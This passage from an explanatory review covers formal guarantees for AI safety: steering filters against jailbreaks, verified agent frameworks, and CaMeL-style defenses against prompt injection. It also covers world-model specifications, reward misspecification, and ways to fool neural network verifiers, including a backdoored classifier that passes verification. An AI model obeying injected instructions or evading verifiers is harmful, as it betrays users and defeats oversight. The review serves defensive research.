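| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer nearly eliminated harmful answers under the standard attacks. Its results under the adaptive attack ranged from excellent on Llama2-7B to poor on Gemma-2-9B, where they also varied widely between runs.

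Tran and colleagues report that the method preserves the models' usefulness, but Qwen2-1.5B lost about half its mathematics score. The strength of the correction doesn't seem to be the cause, since the score was just as low with α at a tenth of its usual value. Three other steering methods produced similar losses on this model.

A larger α gives more protection but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of the adaptive attack from 25% to 3%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 56% to 38%.

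The theorem is about b and applies to the text only if b captures what people mean by harm, so the 53% on Gemma-2-9B doesn't contradict it. Tran and colleagues say explicitly that they offer no worst-case guarantee for text. Their evidence about what a model writes comes from tests, as it does for fine-tuning. BarrierSteer's practical advantages are that it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds only 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrects, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method in its standard setting.

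### Keeping a distance from the boundary

In the example with ẋ = u, the state gets arbitrarily close to the limit without crossing it, so a small error in the score or the equations could carry it across. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that keeps the state a fixed distance from the boundary.

They start with a toxicity score for the last token and a threshold γ. The clearance h is γ minus the score. The designer picks a margin ε that h must never reach and a larger target clearance h_c. The filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, which goes to infinity at the margin, such as

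V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε)).

V falls as h rises. The filter enforces

V̇ ≤ −β(V − V(h_c)),

for some β > 0. If V starts above V(h_c), the difference shrinks at least as fast as e^(−βt). If V starts below V(h_c), it can rise towards that value but not past it. Either way, V never exceeds the larger of V(h(0)) and V(h_c). Since a smaller V means a larger clearance, this gives

h(t) ≥ min{h(0), h_c}.

Singh and colleagues use γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2. If a run starts with a clearance of 0.4, its clearance never drops below 0.3. If it starts at 0.15, its clearance never drops below 0.15 and is at least 0.25 after one unit of time.

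The filter adjusts the numbers that represent the first token. These affect the last token only through attention, so the adjustment, like the car's acceleration, influences how fast ḣ changes rather than ḣ itself. The theorem therefore applies to prompts whose clearance starts below h_c only if the clearance is already rising fast enough. It also requires that the adjustment always has some effect on the score and can be as large as necessary.

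The theorem applies to an idealised transformer whose layers are treated as a continuous flow of time. This model omits causal masking (the rule that a token can use information only from earlier tokens), the rounding of numbers and the random sampling of tokens. The toxicity score must be smooth enough to differentiate twice, so a developer with an ordinary classifier would have to replace it with a smooth approximation. Singh and colleagues say that their guarantees concern this model and this score, not the behaviour of a deployed language model.

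Singh and colleagues simulated the filter on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% breached the margin of 0.1, which the theorem rules out. They suggest that the breaches occurred because the theorem assumes continuous updates, while the simulation holds each command until the next update, as in the example where a held command carried x to 1.1. They have not yet checked whether shorter intervals remove the breaches.

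The margin also made the new filter's corrections about 56 times as large as the ordinary filter's, by root mean square. The new filter did better when Singh and colleagues added worst-case disturbances to the corrections, but its advantage shrank when they were doubled. With disturbances of up to 0.1, 18% of its runs crossed the threshold, compared with 55% for the ordinary filter. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%.

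Singh and colleagues prove a stronger result than Tran and colleagues, but for a system much less like a working language model. Their bound holds for as long as the state stays where the filter has an effect, while the theorem for BarrierSteer covers one step at a time.

### Proving the program around the model

An agent acts through a framework, an ordinary program that reads the model's output, carries out the requested action and returns the result. The framework is code that people wrote and can read, so software verification applies to it.

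Suppose a framework accepts only requests to read a file, and keeps a list of the files it has read. For each request, it checks whether the file is in a folder called the workspace. If so, it reads the file and adds it to the list; otherwise, it does nothing. The invariant is that every file on the list is in the workspace. It holds at the start because the list is empty. Each request either adds a file from the workspace or leaves the list unchanged, so the invariant still holds after every step. This argument covers all possible requests, so it applies whether they come from a carefully trained model, a malicious one or a random number generator.

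Moon and Varshney generalise this argument with containment verification. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the model as a function with no code inside. Dafny therefore treats any value of the type "action" as a possible output, and accepts the proof only if the policy holds for all of them.

The proof connects two state machines, an abstract description of safe behaviour and a detailed model of the framework's main loop. Moon and Varshney show that every step of the detailed machine matches an abstract step with the same action, and that the detailed step satisfies the policy whenever the abstract one does. Dafny separately checks that the abstract machine satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions. The detailed machine therefore satisfies it too.

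Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, with an interface of four action types. The policy lets the agent read files only in the workspace, use only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two agent workflows, each in two ways. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. They also compiled the verified code to Python and ran it on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only permitted events.

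A program can prove a trivial statement as easily as a useful one, so they also tested the specifications. A proof had to fail after they removed its main content, and again after a language model inserted a plausible mistake. The tests missed one fault, in a workflow where a language model that could see the framework's code left a field empty. The policy required something of every entry in that field, which is trivially true when there are no entries.

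The theorem applies to the detailed state machine, but no proof connects this machine to the running Python program at the level of timing, concurrency or hardware. Moon and Varshney assume that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface, and they recommend running the agent inside a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what a program can do.

A more basic limit is that the policy can mention only typed actions, their arguments and the recorded state. A developer can require that payments go only to approved accounts, but not that a message is honest, because honesty depends on what the message means. Narrower actions also make the guarantee stronger. If one permitted action is to run any command on the computer, a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions guarantees very little.

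*Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) applies a similar idea to the content of a model's work. A fixed program has a model write code and passes the result to a guard, such as a syntax check or a set of tests. If the guard rejects the code, the program stays at the same step and sends the error message back to the model. The invariant is that every completed step has passed its guard. In trials on three coding tasks with 13 small models, this method raised success rates by up to 66 percentage points among models that could follow the instructions, and used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation. The invariant guarantees only what the guard checks, so code can pass a set of tests and still be wrong.

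### Keeping data apart from instructions

An agent may take an action that is permitted by itself, but on behalf of the wrong person. An agent that reads email receives text from strangers along with its user's request, and its language model processes both as one sequence of tokens. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction in text that it should have treated only as data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data inside a model's input as an open research problem, and asks whether anyone can build a model that provably keeps them separate.

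CaMeL, the system Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids that problem by dividing the work between two models. Garby, Gordon and Sands explain how it works in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, without ever reading untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values to the program, but it cannot use any tools.

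If a user asks the agent to find an invoice in the inbox and pay it, the privileged model writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and sends the payment. An email cannot add a step to the program, because no model that reads the email can write steps. But the email supplies the account number, so CaMeL labels each value with its source and checks the labels before any sensitive action. A payment to an account number from an email would fail a policy that requires the number to come from the user.

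The labels are useful only if they follow the data through every calculation. If a program adds an untrusted number to a trusted one, the sum must be labelled untrusted. Debenedetti and colleagues did not prove that CaMeL has this property, and they called formalisation a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved that the property holds for every program in that language, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs.

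Their main theorem is a form of noninterference. If two runs of a program differ only in their untrusted inputs, the trusted results have the same probabilities in both, though untrusted data may still affect whether the program finishes. The theorem uses probabilities because a language model's answers are random. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the proof. Lean also runs the interpreter that calls the language model, so the theorem applies to the program that operates the agent. Moon and Varshney instead prove theirs about a mathematical model of the program. Developers still have to label the data sources correctly and put the right checks in front of sensitive tools.

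Another design restricts what kind of data may pass to the privileged model. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the quarantined model can return only integers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain an instruction. An agent that fixes bugs could learn a reported bug's number and category, but not the wording of the report. A value can still be false. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that separation alone probably won't be enough, because harmful data can affect an agent's actions even if the agent follows no outside instructions.

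### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues measured how much these rules reduce task completion on the banking section of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The section has 16 tasks, each with nine attacks. They ran CaMeL three times on every task without attacks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of the two models they tried, about half as many as with the checks off. In the attacked runs that finished, the checks blocked every attack.

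TypeGuard, another system with similar rules, shows the same pattern. It completed 15 of 21 tasks in a messaging program without its policies and eight with them. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. According to Garby and colleagues, TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of the tasks need a flow of data that no secure policy would allow. If a user tells an agent to make whatever payment a text file specifies, the file has to control the payment. The invariant forbids this, so even better software could not complete the task while the rule is in force.

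Much of the protection does not depend on the label checks, which account for the lost tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that the program for the user's task would never contain. Dividing the work between two models is generally enough to stop these attacks. The other 47 combinations need the label checks.

Garby and colleagues recover the lost tasks by letting a program endorse untrusted data, which means explicitly marking it as trusted. The privileged model writes the endorsements into the program's code, where a reviewer can see them, before the agent reads any untrusted data. With endorsement, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models.

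Each model faced the 47 harder combinations three times. Garby and colleagues don't count these repeats as independent, so even 141 successes out of 141 show only that the resistance rate is probably above 92.4%.

The unconditional guarantee covers only programs that endorse nothing. Both successful attacks were on a task where the user asks the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the program endorsed the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocks the attack but cannot make the payment when the file is genuine.

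## Can the safety property and the world be written down?

CaMeL's payment rule can be stated exactly because it concerns the label on an account number. Most of what people want from an assistant is harder to state. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs that formal verification needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. Someone must write these down before a verifier can check anything.

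A pendulum that a motor has to balance can be described briefly. Its state is an angle and a speed, its equation of motion comes from mechanics, and its target is the upright position at rest. An engineer can measure how far the pendulum is from that target and look for a function that decreases along every trajectory.

### What "upright" would mean for an assistant

An assistant's state can be defined in several ways. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that alignment researchers should use control theory. It sketches a toy model in which the state is the list w of a language model's parameters, and training moves w towards a target list. A safety score y, such as toxicity, equals cᵀw plus noise, where c is a known list of coefficients.

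This toy model has a state, a target and a distance, but the distance between two parameter lists doesn't measure how differently the models behave. If a programmer swaps two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, many parameters change but every answer stays the same. The vocabulary swap in the Mamba example, by contrast, reverses the advice.

The text of the conversation could also serve as the state. An equilibrium would then be a text that the assistant never leaves, and stability would mean that conversations return to it after a user pushes them away. This is undesirable because good conversations about different subjects, such as tax and knitting, have no reason to end in the same place. An assistant that answers every message with silence has a perfectly stable equilibrium but is useless. Measuring distance is a problem here too, since "take two tablets" and "take ten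 tablets" differ by one word but can have very different effects.

A barrier function needs only a safe set, not an equilibrium, so it suits "harmless conversation" better than a Lyapunov function does. But someone still has to define the safe set, and using a toxicity score as the barrier only replaces people's judgement with a classifier's. The text alone may not determine whether a reply is safe. A nurse and a person in despair may ask the same question about an overdose. Any function of the text gives the same reply the same value in both conversations, so the state would have to include facts about the reader.

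### World model, specification and verifier

Researchers who want proofs about advanced AI accept that they have to model the world outside the machine. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most kinds of work). In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about that paper, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" meant the laws of physics would make the harm impossible.

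Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader programme that also accepts weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

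The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives examples from each ranking.

| Component | Low on the scale | Middle | High on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have audited | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics |
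| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Logical formulas that use networks to recognise human concepts | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Automated search for failures | A proof short enough for people to check |

They acknowledge that some specifications are very hard to write, such as one for a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box model. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

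### Conservative models and narrow specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues think a guarantee is possible without an accurate prediction of everything. A world model can list things that people might do without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier can prove that the system is safe for all of them.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot moves at 1 metre per second and can stop in half a second, which takes 0.25 metres. If the model lets a nearby person walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, that person can cover 1 metre while the robot brakes. A robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.25 metres will stop before they touch. The proof covers every path the model allows, so nobody has to predict which one the person will take.

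However, a more cautious model also restricts the robot more. If the model allows for people running at 10 metres per second, the robot has to brake at 5.25 metres and may hardly move in a busy warehouse. Seshia and colleagues warn that, for a car in rush-hour traffic, a model that allows too many behaviours would probably produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless.

Engineers can also choose a narrower property. Seshia and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to specify a network that tells people from other objects, but it is easy to specify that a car using the network keeps a minimum distance from everything. Dalrymple and colleagues adopt this idea and list other narrow targets, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in a permitted area.

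The guarantee can account for possible errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Like other per-step guarantees, this one weakens as the system runs longer.

Some critics think the world is too complex for any useful model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI could find one harmful plan that works using a model too incomplete to prove that every plan is safe. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

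### The objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has such proofs about how machines behave in the physical world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out certain program faults but didn't cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, removing every software fault would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

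Dangers that involve living things are even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to someone requires simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state. Scientists at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes.

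Misinformation might be even harder to model, because a developer can't know who will read a chatbot's answer or what they will do with it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with the modelling and measurement that have to come first.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular tool for testing software, makes a more general objection in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves that an AI is safe according to a world model has only moved the problem, because they now have to convince others that the model matches reality. A simple inequality shows why this matters:

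probability of harm ≤ probability that the model or specification is wrong + probability of a violation within the model.

Even a perfect proof makes only the last term zero. If experts think there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important, the proof cannot support a bound below 5%. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

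Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. People will keep using machine learning where it outperforms explicit programs, and someone will have to deal with the remaining risk.

### Omohundro's reply

In the discussion under Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both papers, agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. No method can verify every possible program, but Omohundro argued that this doesn't matter because engineers can design the systems they need so that a proof is possible.

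Omohundro also pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. A weight on a spring follows mẍ = −kx, where m is its mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. Its energy E = ½mẋ² + ½kx² never changes, so |x| can never exceed √(2E/k). If m and k are both 1 and the weight starts at rest at x = 1, then E is ½ and the weight never goes beyond 1. As with Lyapunov's method, this bound doesn't require computing the trajectory, which answers the claim that a long-term guarantee always requires a long simulation. But someone has to find a quantity that bounds the system's behavior as energy does here, and Omohundro did not offer one for an infection or for public opinion.

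Another argument was that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Knowing these laws doesn't resolve Dickson's point about missing data. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

The reply is most convincing where it narrows the goal. Omohundro wants infrastructure designed so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break specified rules, such as a rule against leaking cryptographic keys. Verified hardware could then limit how much computing power an AI can use. Such properties are much easier to write down because they concern machines that people designed. But they don't cover everything an AI might do. A correct proof about the hardware doesn't prevent an AI from persuading an employee to hand over a password.

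### A speed limit and a ban on helping to cause disease

The objections are much weaker against a robot's speed limit than against a ban on helping to cause disease. Suppose the robot must stay at or below 1 metre per second. Its speed v follows v̇ = u + d, where u is the commanded acceleration and d stands for slopes, loads and anything else the engineer doesn't know exactly. Tests suggest that d is never above 0.2 and that the speedometer is never wrong by more than 0.05. The computer holds each command for 0.1 seconds.

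If the speedometer shows s, the true speed is at most s + 0.05. By the end of the interval, it can be at most

s + 0.05 + 0.1(u + 0.2).

This stays within the limit if u ≤ 9.3 − 10s. At a reading of 0.9, the filter allows an acceleration of up to 0.3. The brakes must also be able to slow the robot at a rate of 1.2, in case it is at the limit and the speedometer shows 1.05.

Dickson's objection still applies, because the values 0.2 and 0.05 come from measurements. But anyone can read these assumptions, and an engineer can test them with a ramp, some heavy loads and a second speedometer. A more cautious bound would also restrict the robot only slightly. If d could be as high as 0.4, the robot could still accelerate at 0.1 when the reading is 0.9. The specification is much narrower than "harm nobody", though, since a heavy robot can crush a hand while moving slowly.

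To apply the ban on helping to cause disease to a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes strands of DNA to order, engineers could require that it never make a sequence on a list of known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues include a machine of this kind among their easier targets. The requirement concerns only strings of letters, so a verifier can prove that the control program refuses every match without having to simulate anyone's body, and Dickson's argument about simulating bodies doesn't apply. However, the list offers no protection against a pathogen that isn't on it.

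The same paper also gives a far more ambitious example, a system that rejects any sequence people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. That requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The objection is strong here. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A more conservative rule would allow only sequences already known to be harmless, but it would block much of the research that depends on new sequences.

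The ban is even harder to write for an assistant. An explanation of how infections spread through a hospital could help a nurse prevent them or help someone else cause them, so whether it contributes to disease depends on what the reader does later. A speed filter, by contrast, needs only one reading and the proposed command to apply its rule.

### How ARIA's programme changed

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. Its first director was David Dalrymple. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verified what the AI proposed.

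In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for this work. General models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon be available anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof, and extended the toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

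Nora Ammann later took over as director. The revised thesis adds a political reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get equally powerful AI without one.

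ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems, though existing projects will run to their scheduled end. In one, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of these chains.

ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement. It doesn't report that researchers tried to specify safety for a supply chain or a power grid and failed, so the change is not evidence that such specifications are impossible. ARIA said it was as convinced of the programme's vision as before, and the revised thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications. But without the second round, there will be less evidence about whether guarantees work in such settings.

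The new focus also makes the specification problem easier. A firewall's job can be stated in terms of the data that enters and leaves a program, and Hatfield-Dodds had already welcomed verified software of this sort. ARIA gives urgency and faster feedback, rather than ease of specification, as its reasons for the choice. A successful firewall would show that AI can help produce proofs about important software, but it wouldn't help much with specifying a harmless assistant.

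Ammann treats specification as unfinished work. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, people have to place more trust in the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also funding tools that help people write these and find their flaws. Another part of the programme is about how groups of people who disagree about acceptable risks could settle on a specification.

### Principles as explicit properties

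In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose writing selected moral principles as properties that a program can check, and using them throughout a model's development. Each property has a priority and may also be a strict rule. A simple function returns 1 if a proposed action violates the property and 0 if it doesn't.

Their demonstration program compares two actions at a time. If only one of them breaks a strict rule, the program picks the other. Otherwise, it counts each action's violations at each priority level, from highest to lowest, and picks the action with fewer at the first level where the counts differ. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. A true answer would violate protection of life, which has priority 100, while a false answer would violate truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program picks the false answer, although nobody wrote an exception for lies that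 save lives. If two actions tie at every level, it reports that the principles don't settle the matter.

Explicit principles let people work out unwelcome consequences in advance. In the published example, non-discrimination is a strict rule and protection of life is not. If one action discriminates and the only alternative endangers a life, the program picks the action that endangers the life. Drechsler and Plump say their ordering is only an illustration, and a user could change it by editing a table. Finding a similar flaw in a neural network's parameters would be much harder.

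But the program works only with true-or-false labels, and some other component has to produce them from a real situation. If that component labels a manipulative message as harmless, the program can follow its rules and still choose the wrong action. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their guarantee depends on these labels. The labels also lose information, since an action that endangers one person gets the same label as an action that endangers a thousand. So far they have demonstrated only how the program compares actions, and have only outlined how to use the results in training.

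### A reward is also a specification

Developers who rely on training face a similar problem, because a reward or a set of preferences is also an imperfect statement of what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, cannot identify a unique reward function.

To see why, suppose each answer has an accuracy score a and a politeness score p. In every comparison, people preferred an answer that was one point higher on both. Any reward of the form

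r = w·a + (1 − w)·p

then puts the preferred answer exactly one point ahead, whatever the value of w. More comparisons of this kind can never reveal how much people care about accuracy.

Suppose training uses w = 0.4, and a new prompt has two likely answers. One is accurate but blunt (a = 1, p = 0), and the other is polite but false (a = 0, p = 1), so their rewards are 0.4 and 0.6. If the original model gives them equally often, the formula for preference optimisation makes the odds of the false answer e^(0.2/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty on moving away from the original model. The false answer is about 1.2 times as likely as the accurate one when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.02.

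A small error in the reward does little damage under weak optimisation but determines almost every answer under strong optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that formal specifications may likewise have to be very accurate if the system is good at finding loopholes.

They also argue that the difficulty of writing specifications is not unique to their programme, because most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do. This is a fair reply, but a mistake in that statement has different effects in a proof than in training. A proof can remain valid while the system does something harmful that the specification omitted. Developers who train a model can also examine its answers and object to one that no rule forbade. However, they find the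 mistake only after the model has made it and someone has noticed, whereas an engineer may find a mistake in a written specification before the system runs.

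## Does a proof hold for the system that is deployed?

Even a correct proof of the right specification may not hold for the deployed system. The proof is about an equation that models the machine and a network that computes with exact numbers, but the real machine follows the equation only roughly, and its computer rounds every result. The engineer also relies on the program that checked the proof and on the software that connects the network to the machine, and either could contain errors.

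### When the machine differs from the equation

The system ẋ = −x converges to zero from every starting state. Now suppose the real machine follows ẋ = −x + d, where d stands for everything the engineer left out, such as wind or friction, and never exceeds 0.2 in size. If d stays at 0.2, the state settles at 0.2 instead of zero. With V = x²/2,

V̇ = −x² + xd ≤ −|x|(|x| − 0.2),

which is negative whenever |x| is above 0.2. The state therefore still approaches the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Solving the equation gives a more precise bound:

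|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)·|x(0)| + 0.2·(1 − e^(−t)).

If the system starts at 5, it is within 0.44 of zero after three units of time, however d varies within its limit.

Control theorists call this property input-to-state stability. A system has it if there are functions β and γ such that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D)

for every starting state and every disturbance that never exceeds D in size. The term β depends on the starting state and fades to zero over time. The term γ is zero when D is zero and grows with D. In the example, β is e^(−t)·|x(0)| and γ(D) is simply D. A small error in the equation then causes only a small error in the final state.

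Asymptotic stability doesn't guarantee this. The system ẋ = −x + xd also converges to zero when d is zero, but if d stays at 1.5, x grows like e^(0.5t).

If the original guarantee is local, a disturbance also shrinks the region it covers. Add d to the cubic example, so that ẋ = −x + x³ + d with |d| ≤ 0.2. Then

V̇ ≤ −|x|(|x| − |x|³ − 0.2),

which is negative when |x| is between 0.21 and 0.87. Any start within 0.87 of zero therefore ends up within about 0.21 of it. A start at 0.9, which converges when d is zero, runs off to infinity if d stays at 0.2.

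A Lyapunov function that works for every machine within a stated error of the model is a robust certificate. If the model's velocity f(x) is wrong by at most δ, the error can raise V̇ by at most δ times the length of the slope of V. The engineer therefore has to prove

∇Vᵀf(x) < −δ‖∇V(x)‖

everywhere in the region except close to the equilibrium. A verifier can check this condition in place of V̇ < 0, but a large δ may leave nothing to prove. In the cubic example, |x| − |x|³ is never above 0.385 for |x| below 1, so the argument fails completely at δ = 0.39. No other V would help, because a constant disturbance of 0.39 drives the state to infinity from zero itself.

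Some model error comes from the verification method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One task is to prove that a drone is stable, but the task replaces the drone's equations with a neural network that approximates them. A proof about that network does not establish that the drone is stable unless someone also bounds the approximation error. Yarbrough and colleagues avoid this error by checking V directly against the smooth equations.

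If engineers learn the model from data, as Li and colleagues allow, they also have to bound its error between the recorded states. Suppose the model is wrong by at most 0.01 at each recorded state, every other state is within 0.05 of a recorded one, and the error changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then the error bound δ is 0.01 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.11. But the limit of 2 is an assumption about the machine, and engineers can't prove it from any finite set of recordings.

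The bound must also hold for the kind of error that occurs in the deployed system. Suppose the controller reacts to an old measurement, so that ẋ(t) = −x(t − τ). With a delay τ of 1, the state still converges. With a delay above π/2 (about 1.57), it swings back and forth by growing amounts. The disturbance caused by the delay, x(t) − x(t − τ), grows with the swings and eventually exceeds 0.2, so the theorem, which assumes |d| ≤ 0.2, no longer applies to this machine.

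Tests on a real machine can reveal such mistakes. *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (2025) describes a method that uses neural networks to find certificates of input-to-state stability from noisy real-world data. This reduces reliance on equations, but a certificate that fits the recorded data still needs to be checked at states between the recorded ones.

Hu and colleagues provide that kind of check for a controller that was learned from data and holds an iron ball in the air at a chosen height. Their proofs succeeded both near the equilibrium and further out, and small errors shrink roughly like e^(−7.5t). V also decreased in a larger region than their guarantee covers. However, this evaluation was numerical, so it doesn't show how well the controller would work with the delays and noise around a real ball.

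### Rounding

The standard 32-bit number format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A neural network computes mostly long sums, and different chips and programs add the terms in different orders. Two computers can therefore get different outputs from the same parameters and input.

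For an ordinary controller, an engineer can include rounding in the disturbance d. If rounding changes the velocity in ẋ = −x + d by at most 0.000001, the state ends up within 0.000001 of zero. Rounding matters more when a property holds by a tiny margin, or when someone has designed the network to exploit rounding errors.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for properties with tiny margins. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to prove for particular images that no slight change to the pixels could alter the label. They then ran the classifiers with five implementations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

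A search across 320 combinations of image and implementation found 82 in which a slightly changed image received a different label, although the verifier had ruled this out. One fast implementation with larger rounding errors failed on 32 of its 64 images, and the other four failed on between 8 and 18 each.

Jia and Rinard deliberately used images at the very edge of what the verifier could prove, so these figures don't measure failure rates for ordinary images. The largest gap in scores that their search overcame was 0.00032. They also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that computes bounds. It proved the property for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the borderline versions, so it produced no false proofs for them. Its bounds were loose enough to leave a margin for rounding.

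To allow for rounding errors, an engineer might prove a property for pixel changes of up to 0.1 but claim it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this margin guarantees nothing, because a network can multiply its scores by any factor, which enlarges the rounding errors too. Using a network they designed themselves, they found false guarantees from CROWN for all five implementations.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, show how much a verifier's result can differ from a network's actual behavior. They designed a network that gives one label to some inputs and another to the rest. The verifier MIPVerify reported that all inputs had the same label. This happened with each of three underlying solvers and at every setting they tried for the simplest version of the network.

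Zombori and colleagues also added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input, to an ordinary digit classifier. The altered classifier passed verification exactly as the original did. Such attacks matter most if a regulator relies on a verifier to certify networks that companies submit. A very small change to the weights stops this attack, but they expect that other attacks are possible.

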